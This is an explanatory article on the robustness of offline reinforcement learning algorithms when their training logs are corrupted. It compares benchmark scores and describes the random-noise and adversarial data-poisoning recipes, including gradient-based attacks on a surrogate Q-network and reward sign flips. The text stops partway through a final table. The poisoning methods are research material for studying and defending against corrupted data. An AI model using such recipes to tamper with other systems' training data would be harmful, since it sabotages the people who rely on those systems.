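# How deep offline reinforcement learning algorithms respond to corrupted states, actions, rewards and transitions

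## What does offline reinforcement learning learn from, and where can its data go wrong?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed record of past behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trying actions, observing what follows and adjusting. In the offline version, the training algorithm has to find the best behaviour it can using only a log left by a human operator, an older controller or a half-trained program. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as an example. Hospitals would not let a partly trained program experiment on patients, but they already hold long histories of symptoms and interventions.

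An online learner with a mistaken estimate soon acts on it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. An offline learner relies on a log and cannot do this, so an error in the log can go uncorrected throughout training. How much harm the error does depends heavily on the algorithm, because algorithms use different parts of the log for different purposes.

### The log, and what algorithms estimate from it

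Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a standard test problem. At each short time step, the state s is a list of 11 numbers that give the robot's height, the angles of its torso and joints, and the matching velocities. The action a is a set of three torques, one per joint. The simulator then returns the next state s' and a reward r. The reward grows with forward speed and includes a bonus for staying upright and a small penalty for applying torque. An episode ends when the robot falls over or after 1,000 steps.

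Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Training usually aims to maximize the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, which gives distant rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

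Many offline algorithms estimate how good states and actions are before, or while, they work out a policy. V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards under some policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. One equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s')]

Here E is the average over possible next states. The equation lets an algorithm learn from single logged steps. For a transition (s, a, r, s'), the algorithm uses its current estimate of V to compute the Q target, r + γV(s'), and moves Q(s, a) slightly towards it. Repeating this many times over the log is called temporal-difference learning.

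Suppose a Hopper step has a reward of 3 and the value network currently estimates the next state's value as 250. The target is then 3 + 0.99 × 250 = 250.5. Nearly all of it comes from the network's own estimate. The log provides the small reward and the next state s' for which the network makes that estimate.

### Why unfamiliar actions cause trouble

A log covers only what the behaviour policy (whatever produced the data) did. If every logged Hopper step uses moderate torques, the Q-network will still output a value for full torque, but no logged step constrains it. Some values for unlogged actions will be too high, and a policy that maximises Q will pick those actions. The inflated values then enter the targets for the preceding steps, and further training spreads them.

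Levine and colleagues use the term distribution shift for the general problem that a network trains on one distribution of inputs and must then work on another. They reproduce an experiment that trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm, on a fixed log from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The return rose at first and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger logs did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause.

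States can shift too, even for a policy that only copies the logged actions. A small mistake can put the robot in a posture that is not in the log, where the next mistake is more likely. If a copying policy errs with probability ε on the logged states, the best general bound on its mistakes over an episode of H steps grows with H²ε, compared with Hε if the learner could collect new data and get correct labels along its own path. For a 1,000-step Hopper episode, the worst cases differ by a factor of 1,000, though policies usually do much better than the worst case.

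Offline algorithms either keep the policy close to the logged actions or use pessimism, which means deliberately lowering the value estimates of actions that the data do not support. Both approaches rely on the log to determine which behaviour is safe, which is sensible when the log is right. But if the log is corrupted, holding a policy close to it can lower performance or steer the policy away from its original objective, as Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*.

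### Which parts of the log each algorithm uses

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the logged action a from the state s. It never uses the reward r or the next state s', so corrupting them doesn't affect it. Yang and colleagues found that cloning scored 19.5 on Hopper whether they corrupted rewards or next states, and whether they used random noise or a deliberate attack. Because cloning ignores rewards, it copies poor actions as closely as good ones.

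*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which adds a penalty to the temporal-difference loss. The penalty is the average Q of actions that currently look attractive minus the average Q of the logged actions, all multiplied by a constant α. Minimising it lowers the Q of unfamiliar actions and raises the Q of logged ones. The policy step then looks for actions with high Q in the logged states. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the estimated value of the policy a lower bound on its true value, but their proof assumes that the logged rewards and next states come from the real environment. A corrupted log breaks that assumption, and if a logged action was corrupted, the penalty raises the value of an action that nobody took.

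EDAC and MSG get their pessimism from an ensemble of Q-networks trained in parallel. The networks' estimates tend to be close for logged state-action pairs, which they all train on, and to differ elsewhere. EDAC, introduced in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021), uses the lowest estimate in both the Q target and the policy step. A plain ensemble sometimes needed as many as 500 networks to learn Hopper stably. EDAC adds a term that makes the networks differ more, which cuts the number needed to as little as a tenth. MSG, introduced in *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022), gives each network its own target and applies pessimism only in the policy step, where the policy maximises the mean estimate minus the spread. Both methods train the policy on the Q estimates, without a term that makes it copy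 the logged actions.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), avoids unfamiliar actions altogether. It fits V(s) to the upper range of the Q values of logged actions and uses that V in the Q target. It then trains the policy by weighted imitation, copying logged actions with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V. So a wrong reward or next state can change how strongly the policy copies an action, but cannot add a new action to those it copies. Newer systems still use IQL as a component, for instance in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). SQL, which Haoran Xu and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same inputs as IQL; *AlignIQL* (2024) describes SQL as a reinterpretation of IQL in the implicit value regularization framework.

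Decision transformers treat control as sequence prediction and don't use value functions. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the logged action from a stretch of recent steps, each consisting of a return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode), a state and an action. At test time the user sets a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it. Rewards enter the model only as sums, so one wrong reward shifts the return-to-go at its own step and at every earlier step of the episode.

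| Algorithm | s | a | r | s' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | Policy input | Action to copy | Unused | Unused |
| CQL | Input to Q and policy | Input to Q; value raised by the penalty term | Q target | Q target |
| EDAC, MSG | Input to all Q-networks and policy | Input to all Q-networks | Q target | Q target |
| IQL, SQL | Input to Q, V and policy | Input to Q; action to copy, with a weight | Q target, hence the weight | Q target, hence the weight |
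| Decision transformer | Part of the input sequence | Part of the input sequence; action to predict | Only within the return-to-go | Only as the following state in the sequence |

An entry in the table means that an error in that column can reach the algorithm, but it doesn't show how much harm the error does. For example, CQL, EDAC, MSG, IQL and SQL all build their Q targets from r and s', but their scores under corruption differ widely.

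The effect of the corruption in the last row also depends on how the data is stored. Temporal-difference methods usually learn from separate transitions, each with its own copy of the next state s', so corrupting s' in one transition can leave the state in the following transition intact. A decision transformer learns from whole trajectories, in which each step's next state is the following step's state, so corrupting one corrupts the other.

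### The benchmark data and the score

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of logs and simulators released so that researchers could compare offline algorithms on common data. The corruption experiments repeatedly use three of its simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d. Each robot has several logs, recorded under different control policies.

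To make the "medium" log, Fu and colleagues trained a policy with SAC, stopped early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. Such a policy scores roughly a third as high as an expert. The "medium-replay" log holds all the data the learner stored while reaching that level, from its first random movements to passable hopping. The "medium-expert" log mixes medium and expert behaviour in equal parts. Yang and colleagues run their main experiments on medium-replay, arguing that data collected throughout training resembles real data more closely than the output of one finished policy.

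The logs also differ in size. Fu and colleagues list 2 million transitions for Hopper medium-expert but only 200,920 for medium-replay, the log used in most corruption tests. Reported sizes for medium-replay vary, partly because later versions of the benchmark changed the data. Chen and colleagues give a range of about 25,000 to 400,000 steps. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives almost 3 million, which is hard to reconcile with either of the other sources.

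Raw returns mean little across robots, so D4RL rescales them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

The random return is the average over 100 episodes of uniformly random actions, and for these robots the expert is a fully trained SAC agent. On Hopper the two reference returns are about −20 and 3,234, so a policy that earns 1,600 scores about 50. Every log for a given robot shares the same two reference points, as *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so a Hopper score of 50 represents the same return whichever log the policy was trained on. Scores can exceed 100 when a policy beats the reference expert, and can fall below 0.

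On clean Hopper medium-replay data, Chen and colleagues report scores of 27.6 for behaviour cloning, 48.6 for CQL and 82.7 for the decision transformer. On medium-expert, the same three score 79.6, 111.0 and 107.6. They took the CQL figures from the original CQL paper instead of rerunning it, a common practice that makes small gaps between methods hard to interpret. Cloning does badly on medium-replay because most of that log is poor hopping. When Chen and colleagues cloned only the top tenth of steps, ranked by the return of their episode, the score rose to 70.6. However, that filter relies on rewards, so unlike ordinary cloning, the method is vulnerable to errors in r.

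These tasks are limited stand-ins for real data. Fu and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves randomness in the environment largely unexplored. The robots follow fixed simulated physics, so a corrupted next state in Hopper breaks an otherwise regular pattern. In a hospital or a market, where the same action can lead to many outcomes, the same amount of corruption might be harder to detect, or it might matter less against the background noise, and tests on this benchmark can't show which.

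### How real logs go wrong

Ordinary faults can corrupt any of the four components. A drifting or noisy joint sensor corrupts s and s', and a faulty record of motor commands corrupts a. People who supply rewards can corrupt r. Yang and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators may give wrong judgements of a language model's answers, by accident or on purpose. Storage faults can damage any field, for example by pairing a state with the action from a neighbouring row. Someone with write access to the log can also tamper with it and choose the changes that do the most harm.

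The corruption experiments all start with a clean log. Researchers corrupt a known part of it, train each algorithm on the result, and test the finished policy in the intact simulator. Because the policy sees correct states when it acts, the drop in score measures only how the bad data affected learning. The same situation arises in practice when a robot's faulty sensor has been replaced but its training data date from before the repair. A large body of work on "robust" offline reinforcement learning studies the reverse case, with clean training data and disturbances at test time.

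## How do experiments corrupt a dataset?

Most published scores for learning from corrupted logs come from a procedure that Yang and colleagues designed for their comparison of offline algorithms. Later papers reuse it, sometimes with substantial changes. The corruption rate c is the fraction of logged entries that the experimenter alters, and the corruption scale ε limits how far each altered entry can move. The main experiments use c = 0.3 and ε = 1, the defaults in Yang and colleagues' released code. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) count 402,000 transitions in version 2 of the Hopper medium-replay log in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, so a 30% attack on its states alters about 120,600 of them.

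### Random noise

To corrupt states at random, the experimenter picks c · N of the N transitions and replaces each state s in them with

ŝ = s + λ · std(s)

Here std(s) is the vector of standard deviations of each state dimension across the whole dataset, and λ is a vector of the same length with entries drawn independently from a uniform distribution between −ε and ε. Actions and next states are corrupted the same way, using their own standard deviations.

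At ε = 1, each number in a state moves by at most one standard deviation, and by half of that on average. But all 11 numbers in a Hopper state move at once and independently, so the altered state can combine joint angles and velocities that the robot would never show together.

Because ε counts standard deviations, the physical size of the noise depends on the dataset. States in medium-replay probably vary more than those recorded from an expert repeating one gait, so the same ε produces larger errors in radians. The right scale also depends on the task. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal, Yang and colleagues found the algorithms more sensitive to noise, so they lowered the corruption rate to 0.2 and the scale for states and next states to 0.3.

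For rewards, the experimenter instead replaces the logged value with one drawn uniformly from between −30ε and 30ε. The range is this wide because the algorithms tolerated small random errors in the rewards, as Anqi Li and colleagues had also observed in 2023, and failed only when the errors were large. At ε = 1, a Hopper step that earns 3 can be given a reward anywhere from −30 to 30. Relative to the clean values, ε = 1 is therefore a much harsher setting for rewards than for states, and any ranking of the four components by damage partly reflects this choice of scale.

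The redrawn rewards average zero and replace 30% of the true ones, so the expected logged reward for a given state and action is 0.7r, where r is the true reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so an algorithm with unlimited data could average the noise away and learn the right behaviour. But the redrawn rewards have a standard deviation of about 17, against a true reward of about 3, and a finite log contains few near-identical steps for the network to average over.

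### Adversarial corruption

Adversarial corruption uses the same c and ε, but each alteration is chosen to do harm. Before corrupting the dataset, Yang and colleagues train EDAC on the clean data to get a set of Q-networks and a policy. In the table, Q_p is the average of these Q-networks and π_p is the policy.

| Component | Random version | Adversarial version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State s | s + λ · std(s) | The ŝ within ε · std(s) of s that minimises Q_p(ŝ, a) |
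| Action a | a + λ · std(a) | The â within ε · std(a) of a that minimises Q_p(s, â) |
| Reward r | A draw from Uniform[−30ε, 30ε] | −ε · r |
| Next state s' | s' + λ · std(s') | The ŝ' within ε · std(s') of s' that minimises Q_p(ŝ', π_p(ŝ')) |

No formula gives the entries that minimise Q_p, so the attacker searches for them with projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking image classifiers. For a state, the search starts from some shift z inside the allowed range. At each step, the attacker computes how Q_p changes with each entry of z, moves z slightly in the direction that lowers Q_p, and clips any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε. Yang and colleagues take 100 steps with a step size of 0.01. The search can stop at a local minimum, so the alteration it finds is bad but not necessarily the worst available.

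All three searches lower a Q value, but they mislead a value-learning algorithm in different ways. The attack on s finds a nearby state in which the logged action would probably have gone badly, and leaves the reward and next state unchanged. The row then pairs a poor action with a good outcome. The attack on a has a similar effect, and also gives any algorithm that copies actions a bad example. The attack on s' instead makes the outcome look worse than it was, which lowers the Q target of an action that may have been good.

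To corrupt rewards, the attacker multiplies them by −ε, which requires no network. With ε = 1, a reward of 3 becomes −3. By the same calculation as in the random case, the expected logged reward at c = 0.3 is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, so the best policy is still the best on average. Yang and colleagues also test ε = 2, which leaves only 0.1r at the same c. Once ε passes 7/3, the average changes sign and the logged rewards favour the opposite of the intended behaviour.

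Flipping the sign of rewards distorts their average more than redrawing them at random does, leaving it at 0.4r rather than 0.7r. But the sign flip's individual errors are far smaller, because no altered reward is larger in magnitude than the original when ε = 1. "Adversarial" is therefore a loose label for this attack, and some algorithms cope better with it than with the random version.

### What the attacker knows

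Apart from the reward flip, these attacks assume an attacker who can read the clean log, has the computing power to train a good offline agent on it, and can write the altered entries back before anyone else trains. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the victim will use, because they attack their own model as a surrogate for the victim's.

An attacker who wanted to do the most damage would choose alterations by their effect on the policy the victim learns, which means training the victim's algorithm, or an approximation of it, inside the search. They would also pick the rows where an alteration does the most harm. The recipe instead picks rows at random and searches for alterations that lower the surrogate's estimate for one row at a time. A score under adversarial corruption therefore reflects one attack that takes fairly little computation, and a stronger attacker with the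 same c and ε could push the score lower.

Yang and colleagues use EDAC as the surrogate, whereas Xu and colleagues use IQL. An attack usually works best on models that resemble the one it was computed on, so an EDAC surrogate may be somewhat unfair to EDAC, and an IQL surrogate to the methods built on IQL. The size of this effect here is unclear, but it is one reason to be careful when comparing adversarial scores across the two papers, even where the rate and scale match.

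Yang and colleagues' code saves the dataset after gradient-based corruption and reloads it for later training. This avoids repeating the 100-step search for each new algorithm and lets different algorithms train on the same altered rows.

### Corrupting everything at once

Mixed corruption alters states, actions, rewards and next states in the same dataset. For each component, the experimenter independently draws c · N rows and corrupts that component in them. A row can therefore have several corrupted components or none.

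A mixed experiment corrupts more than a fraction c of the rows, because it corrupts each of the four components independently at rate c. At c = 0.2, a row stays intact with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Another 41% of rows have exactly one bad entry, and the remaining 18% have two or more. Even at c = 0.1, about a third of the rows contain an error. A mixed experiment at 0.2 is therefore a harsher test than a single-component experiment at 0.3.

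A different research group later tested corruption of the same four components, both separately and together, in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### Two ways of storing a state

Yang and colleagues store the data as transitions, so each row keeps its own copy of the next state. They corrupt that copy independently of the matching state in the following row, so an attack on one does not change the other.

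Researchers give three reasons for corrupting each component separately. Separate attacks show which component each algorithm is most sensitive to. Value-learning methods commonly load rows of state, action, reward and next state into memory, where a hardware fault or an intruder could change any one entry. This row format also matches how theorists describe contaminated data. The researchers leave aside the case where the log stores each state only once.

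Xu and colleagues study that case. They store the data as trajectories and corrupt a fraction c of the entries of one kind across all trajectories. The noise formulas stay the same, but there is no separate next-state attack. Value-learning methods take their transitions from the corrupted sequence, so each altered state appears in two transitions.

When 30% of states are altered, the probability that both s and s' in a transition are unaltered is 0.7² = 49%, so 51% of transitions contain at least one bad state. A value-learning algorithm therefore faces a state attack and a next-state attack at the same time, each at the full 30% rate. Xu and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the steep losses that two value-learning methods designed to resist corruption suffer when states are corrupted.

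Xu and colleagues give their decision transformers sequences of 20 steps. When 30% of states are corrupted at random, an average of six states in each sequence are wrong, and about one sequence in 1,250 has no corrupted states (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008).

| What is corrupted | Unit of training data | Left intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States, c = 0.3, transition storage | One transition | 70% |
| States, c = 0.3, trajectory storage | One transition | 0.7² = 49% |
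| States, c = 0.3, trajectory storage | A 20-step stretch | 0.7²⁰ = 0.08% |
| All four components, c = 0.2, transition storage | One transition | 0.8⁴ = 41% |
| States, actions and rewards, c = 0.3, trajectory storage | One transition | 0.7⁴ = 24% |

The bottom row is the mixed setting of Xu and colleagues. They corrupt only states, actions and rewards, but a transition cut from the sequence contains four of these entries because it includes two states.

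These figures count errors but don't measure how much those errors hurt performance. A stretch with six corrupted states also has 14 clean ones, and a model that reads all 20 may be able to estimate where the robot was. A value-learning method that samples one transition has no other steps to compare it with. So the 0.08% figure doesn't imply that decision transformers do badly, and in the experiments they often still perform well when states are corrupted.

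Reward errors reach a decision transformer through the return-to-go, which is the sum of the remaining rewards. At c = 0.3, a sum of ten rewards has only about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of containing no errors. Nearly every return-to-go in the log is therefore at least slightly wrong, although independent errors partly cancel in a long sum.

Which format is more realistic depends on the fault. Trajectory storage better describes a bad joint sensor, which produces one wrong reading that any program later building transitions from the recording will copy into both transitions that contain it. Damage to a finished file of transitions, or tampering with it, can change one copy but not the other.

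In the transition format, if the rows of a clean log are still in their original order, the s' of each row matches the s of the next, except where an episode ends. After an attack on next states alone, any other mismatch marks an altered row, and copying the state from the following row repairs it exactly. Someone who had kept the order of the log could therefore easily undo some of the most damaging corruption in these experiments, but the usual value-learning algorithms sample rows separately and never make this comparison. The repair fails under trajectory storage because both copies of the state carry the same error.

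The two papers also apply their corruption rates to logs of very different sizes. To study scarce data, Xu and colleagues keep a random 10% of the medium-replay trajectories in their main experiments and corrupt what is left. For Hopper that leaves 32,921 transitions, of which about 16,000 have a correct s and s' after 30% of states are altered. The full log with the same nominal attack under transition storage has about 281,000 intact rows, more than 17 times as many. Both experiments are described as "30% of states, one standard deviation", but they pose rather different problems, so their scores are not directly comparable.

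### Earlier attacks, and the worst case in theory

The recipe has a predecessor. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, attacked rewards and next states, with random and adversarial versions of each. The formulas are almost the same, but the settings vary from task to task:

- Random rewards came from a range of −30 to 30, in 20% of rows for HalfCheetah and Hopper and 30% for Walker2d.
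- Random noise hit the next states in 20% of HalfCheetah rows with ε = 2, and in only 10% of Hopper and Walker2d rows with ε = 0.5.
- The adversarial reward attack multiplied rewards by −3 on two robots, and by −5 on Hopper.
- The search for harmful next states took 10 steps instead of 100. Its surrogate was MSG for two of the robots and EDAC for Hopper, where EDAC did much better on clean data.

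Measured roughly by multiplying the rate by the scale, HalfCheetah received eight times as much random next-state noise per row as Hopper. Scores within one task still allow a fair comparison of algorithms, but comparing scores across tasks makes little sense. The later recipe makes comparisons across tasks more meaningful by fixing c and ε.

Theorists usually assume a stronger adversary. In the model that Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues analysed in 2022, the adversary takes a clean log and may choose a given fraction of its tuples (ε in their notation, corresponding to c here) and rewrite them without limit. A guarantee under this model would also cover the milder attacks in the experiments if its other assumptions hold. For Zhang and colleagues, those assumptions include an environment with a simple linear structure.

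The corrupted fraction has to be counted in whole tuples, however. As calculated earlier, mixed corruption at c = 0.2 affects 59% of tuples, and 30% state corruption in stored trajectories affects 51%. If an adversary can rewrite half of the data arbitrarily, no method can offer a worst-case guarantee, because the forged half could be as consistent with a different environment as the genuine half is with the real one. Algorithms that still learn something at these rates can do so because the noise is bounded and falls on random rows.

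Ye and colleagues measure the total amount of corruption instead. They add up how far the corruption moves the Q target at each logged step to get a cumulative level ζ, so a log with a small error in every row can have the same ζ as a log with a few enormous errors. This measure suits sensor noise better than a count of bad rows does. In practice they approximate ζ as the number of altered rows times ε, and they concede that this may not hold for their reward attacks.

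Their theory also assumes the corruption happens earlier. The adversary changes the reward and next state during data collection, before the collector sees them, so the collector's next action responds to a false state and the rest of the trajectory changes too. In their experiments, they instead alter a finished log, so the collector had already responded to the true states and only the record is wrong.

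### Faults that the recipe does not imitate

All of the random attacks alter each row independently, but many real faults persist. A joint sensor that slowly drifts will be off by nearly the same amount, in the same direction, for thousands of consecutive steps, so averaging over those steps doesn't remove the error. The drift also affects s and s' almost equally, so the movement from one state to the next still looks natural. In the recipe, a state jumps by up to a standard deviation and the next one may be back in place, which leaves a visible break in the motion. A method that detects such breaks could do well in these experiments and still miss the drift.

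Errors can also depend on the situation. A person who scores behaviour will misjudge hard cases more often than easy ones, and a sensor may fail mainly during violent movements. The earlier calculation, in which random rewards only shrink the average to 0.7r, holds only if errors are equally likely for every state and action. If they cluster around certain actions, the average reward for those actions changes relative to the others, which can change which policy looks best in the log.

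Finally, whole trajectories can be bad, for instance because one robot in a fleet had a wrongly mounted sensor or because an attacker contributed complete forged episodes. The main comparisons of deep algorithms leave this case out, but some other work addresses it. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Fan Wu and colleagues (2022) for certifying how many poisoned trajectories a learner can tolerate, and Xu and colleagues cite a study by Johannes Ackermann and colleagues (2024) of rewards and dynamics that change from one trajectory to another. Bad trajectories leave far more long stretches of clean data than scattered errors at the same rate. If 30% of the 2,041 Hopper episodes were bad from start to finish, the other 1,429 would be entirely clean, and so would about 70% of the 20-step stretches. If 30% of states were corrupted at random instead, only 0.08% of those stretches would be clean.

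## How much does each algorithm lose, and which component does the most damage?

The main benchmark here is by Yang and colleagues. They added random noise to one component at a time, with c = 0.3 and ε = 1, in the medium-replay logs of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, which gives 12 settings across three robots and four components. They then trained seven algorithms on each corrupted log for three million steps. Each score is the average of four training runs with different random seeds, each evaluated over 10 episodes in the clean simulator.

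The seventh algorithm, Robust IQL (RIQL), is Yang and colleagues' modification of IQL. It rescales the states, fits its Q-networks with a loss that gives outliers less weight, and uses a low estimate from an ensemble instead of a single Q value. The table gives means over the three robots, recomputed from the published scores. The last column is the published average loss relative to clean data.

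| Algorithm | s corrupted | a corrupted | r corrupted | s' corrupted | Mean | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 68.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 61.5% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 42.3% |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 45.0% |
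| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 31.2% |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 17.0% |

Algorithms with similar overall means can respond very differently to each type of corruption. EDAC and behaviour cloning have means within 0.2 points of each other, but cloning scores between 21 and 26 whatever the corruption, while EDAC has the best score of any algorithm under noisy actions and scores about 1 when states or next states are noisy. EDAC would therefore be a good choice if only the motor commands in a log were unreliable, but close to the worst choice if a joint sensor were faulty.

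Cloning is a useful baseline because an algorithm that scores below it has gained nothing from the rewards. RIQL beats cloning in 11 of the 12 settings, IQL in 10, SQL in seven, CQL in six, MSG in five and EDAC in four. No algorithm beats cloning on HalfCheetah with noisy states, where cloning scores 33.4 and RIQL comes second with 27.3.

### Which component does the most damage?

Noise in the next state does the most damage to CQL and IQL, judging by the means. SQL and RIQL lose the most from noise in the state, which this literature usually calls the observation. Either kind of noise ruins the two ensemble methods, EDAC and MSG. Averaged over the five existing value-learning algorithms (all but cloning and RIQL), noisy states and noisy next states do nearly equal harm, with scores of 12.7 and 12.3. The average is 38.9 with noisy rewards and 58.7 with noisy actions, which do the least harm.

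The means over robots are a little misleading, because whether noisy states or noisy next states do more harm depends on the robot. With noisy next states, IQL scores 1.3 on Hopper, 17.7 on Walker2d and 36.7 on HalfCheetah, but on HalfCheetah noisy states hurt it more (21.4). CQL has the same pattern. It scores about zero on Hopper and Walker2d with noisy next states, and 29.2 on HalfCheetah, where noisy states bring it down to 9.0. For RIQL, noisy next states do more harm than noisy states only on Hopper.

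HalfCheetah may differ because its episodes don't end early. Xu and colleagues count 202 episodes and 202,000 transitions in its log, so every episode runs for 1,000 steps, while Hopper episodes average about 197 steps. A modest flaw in a Hopper policy can make the robot fall, which ends the episode and loses the remaining reward. Early endings can't be the whole explanation, since EDAC also scores about 2 on HalfCheetah when states or next states are noisy.

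The effect of reward noise on EDAC also varies by robot. With noisy rewards, EDAC scores 38.6 on HalfCheetah, 4.3 on Walker2d and 2.6 on Hopper. On Walker2d and Hopper, reward noise harms EDAC nearly as much as state or transition noise, and only action noise is harmless.

### The ranking depends on the choice of scale

Ranking the components by damage requires a way to judge when two alterations are equally large. The benchmark measures changes to states, actions and next states in standard deviations, but the noise moves every number in the corrupted component, and a Hopper state has 11 numbers while an action has only three. Measured as a distance in standardised units, a corrupted state typically moves by √(11/3), or about 1.9, and a corrupted action by √(3/3), or 1. This difference could partly explain why action noise appears harmless.

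If Yang and colleagues had also moved rewards by at most one standard deviation, instead of redrawing them from a much wider range, rewards would most likely have ranked as the least damaging component. It is therefore safe to conclude that rewards matter less than states at this scale, because the reward errors are already enormous, but much less safe to conclude that rewards matter more than actions.

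Yang and colleagues also doubled ε to 2 on Walker2d and Hopper. The table shows the means over those two robots at ε = 1 and ε = 2.

| Algorithm | s corrupted | a corrupted | r corrupted | s' corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDAC | 0 → 1 | 92 → 55 | 3 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| CQL | 31 → 21 | 66 → 17 | 70 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| SQL | 3 → 7 | 75 → 59 | 43 → 21 | 20 → 16 |
| IQL | 40 → 49 | 74 → 73 | 68 → 59 | 10 → 6 |
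| RIQL | 45 → 53 | 88 → 88 | 84 → 83 | 65 → 62 |

Action noise does little damage to CQL at ε = 1 but severe damage at ε = 2, where it hurts more than state noise. EDAC also tolerates only the weaker action noise, and on Hopper its score falls from 100.8 to 31.9 when the noise increases. So the claim that actions seldom matter holds for noise of about one standard deviation, but for some algorithms it fails when the noise is not much stronger.

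The doubling hardly affects IQL and RIQL, and both do somewhat better with the larger noise in the states. On Walker2d, RIQL rises from 28.4 to 50.3. Perhaps a state far outside the robot's normal range interferes less with what the network learns about normal states than a slightly wrong state does. The improvement could also be chance, as RIQL's four runs had a spread of 7.7 points with the smaller noise and 11.5 with the larger.

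### What the average loss measures

The percentages in the first table are averages of relative losses. For each of the 12 settings, one takes

(clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

and then averages the results. Cloning makes it possible to check this reading. Since it never uses rewards, its scores under reward corruption are also its clean scores: 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper. Putting those into the formula gives an average loss of 0.44%, which matches the published 0.4%.

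The six settings with corrupted rewards or next states contribute exactly zero to that figure. Without them, the average loss is still only 0.9%, because a loss and a gain nearly cancel. Noisy states reduce cloning's performance by 12% on average, including 40% on Walker2d, while noisy actions appear to improve it by 10%.

The improvement is almost certainly luck. Cloning's clean Walker2d score is 16.0 with a spread of 7.4, so a score of 18.1 with noisy actions is well within the normal variation. We would expect noisy actions to do no harm here, because the noise has a mean of zero and a network that minimises squared error learns the average action for each state. Given enough similar states, the noise averages out, leaving the target unchanged.

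That condition does not hold in smaller logs. Xu and colleagues ran cloning on nine tasks: the three robot tasks with 10% of their data, three Kitchen tasks in which a simulated arm operates appliances, and three Adroit tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates objects. Cloning averaged 38.9 with corrupted rewards, which is equivalent to clean data because cloning ignores rewards. It averaged 27.2 with 30% of the states corrupted and 26.6 with 30% of the actions corrupted, a loss of about 30% in both cases. On the smallest log, a Kitchen task with 3,680 transitions, noisy actions lowered its score from 36.0 to 3.5.

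Larger imitation models also perform worse when their training data is corrupted. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised training of a robot policy lost 5.1 percentage points on LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, when the training actions were noisy. With noisy actions, truncated trajectories and noisy labels combined, it lost 12.9 points on LIBERO and 17.8 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. The 0.4% figure therefore applies to three simulated robots with fairly large logs and a low clean score, and does not show that imitation is immune to corruption in general.

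The percentage loss also depends on each algorithm's clean score. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) lists clean IQL scores of 45, 95 and 73 for the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay logs. Measured against those scores, IQL loses about 35% on average, fairly close to the published 31.2%. However, the paper's clean score for cloning on Hopper is 30, compared with 19.5 in the corruption benchmark, so the benchmark may make cloning look slightly easier to beat than it should.

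The score after corruption is more useful than the size of the loss for choosing an algorithm. EDAC loses more than MSG on average (68.5% against 61.5%) but scores higher after corruption. Cloning has the smallest loss but scores less than half as much as RIQL.

### Better data

Yang and colleagues repeated the random tests on the medium-expert logs.

| Algorithm | s corrupted | a corrupted | r corrupted | s' corrupted | Mean |
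| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 70 | 67 | 70 | 70 | 69.3 |
| EDAC | −1 | 39 | 29 | 10 | 19.4 |
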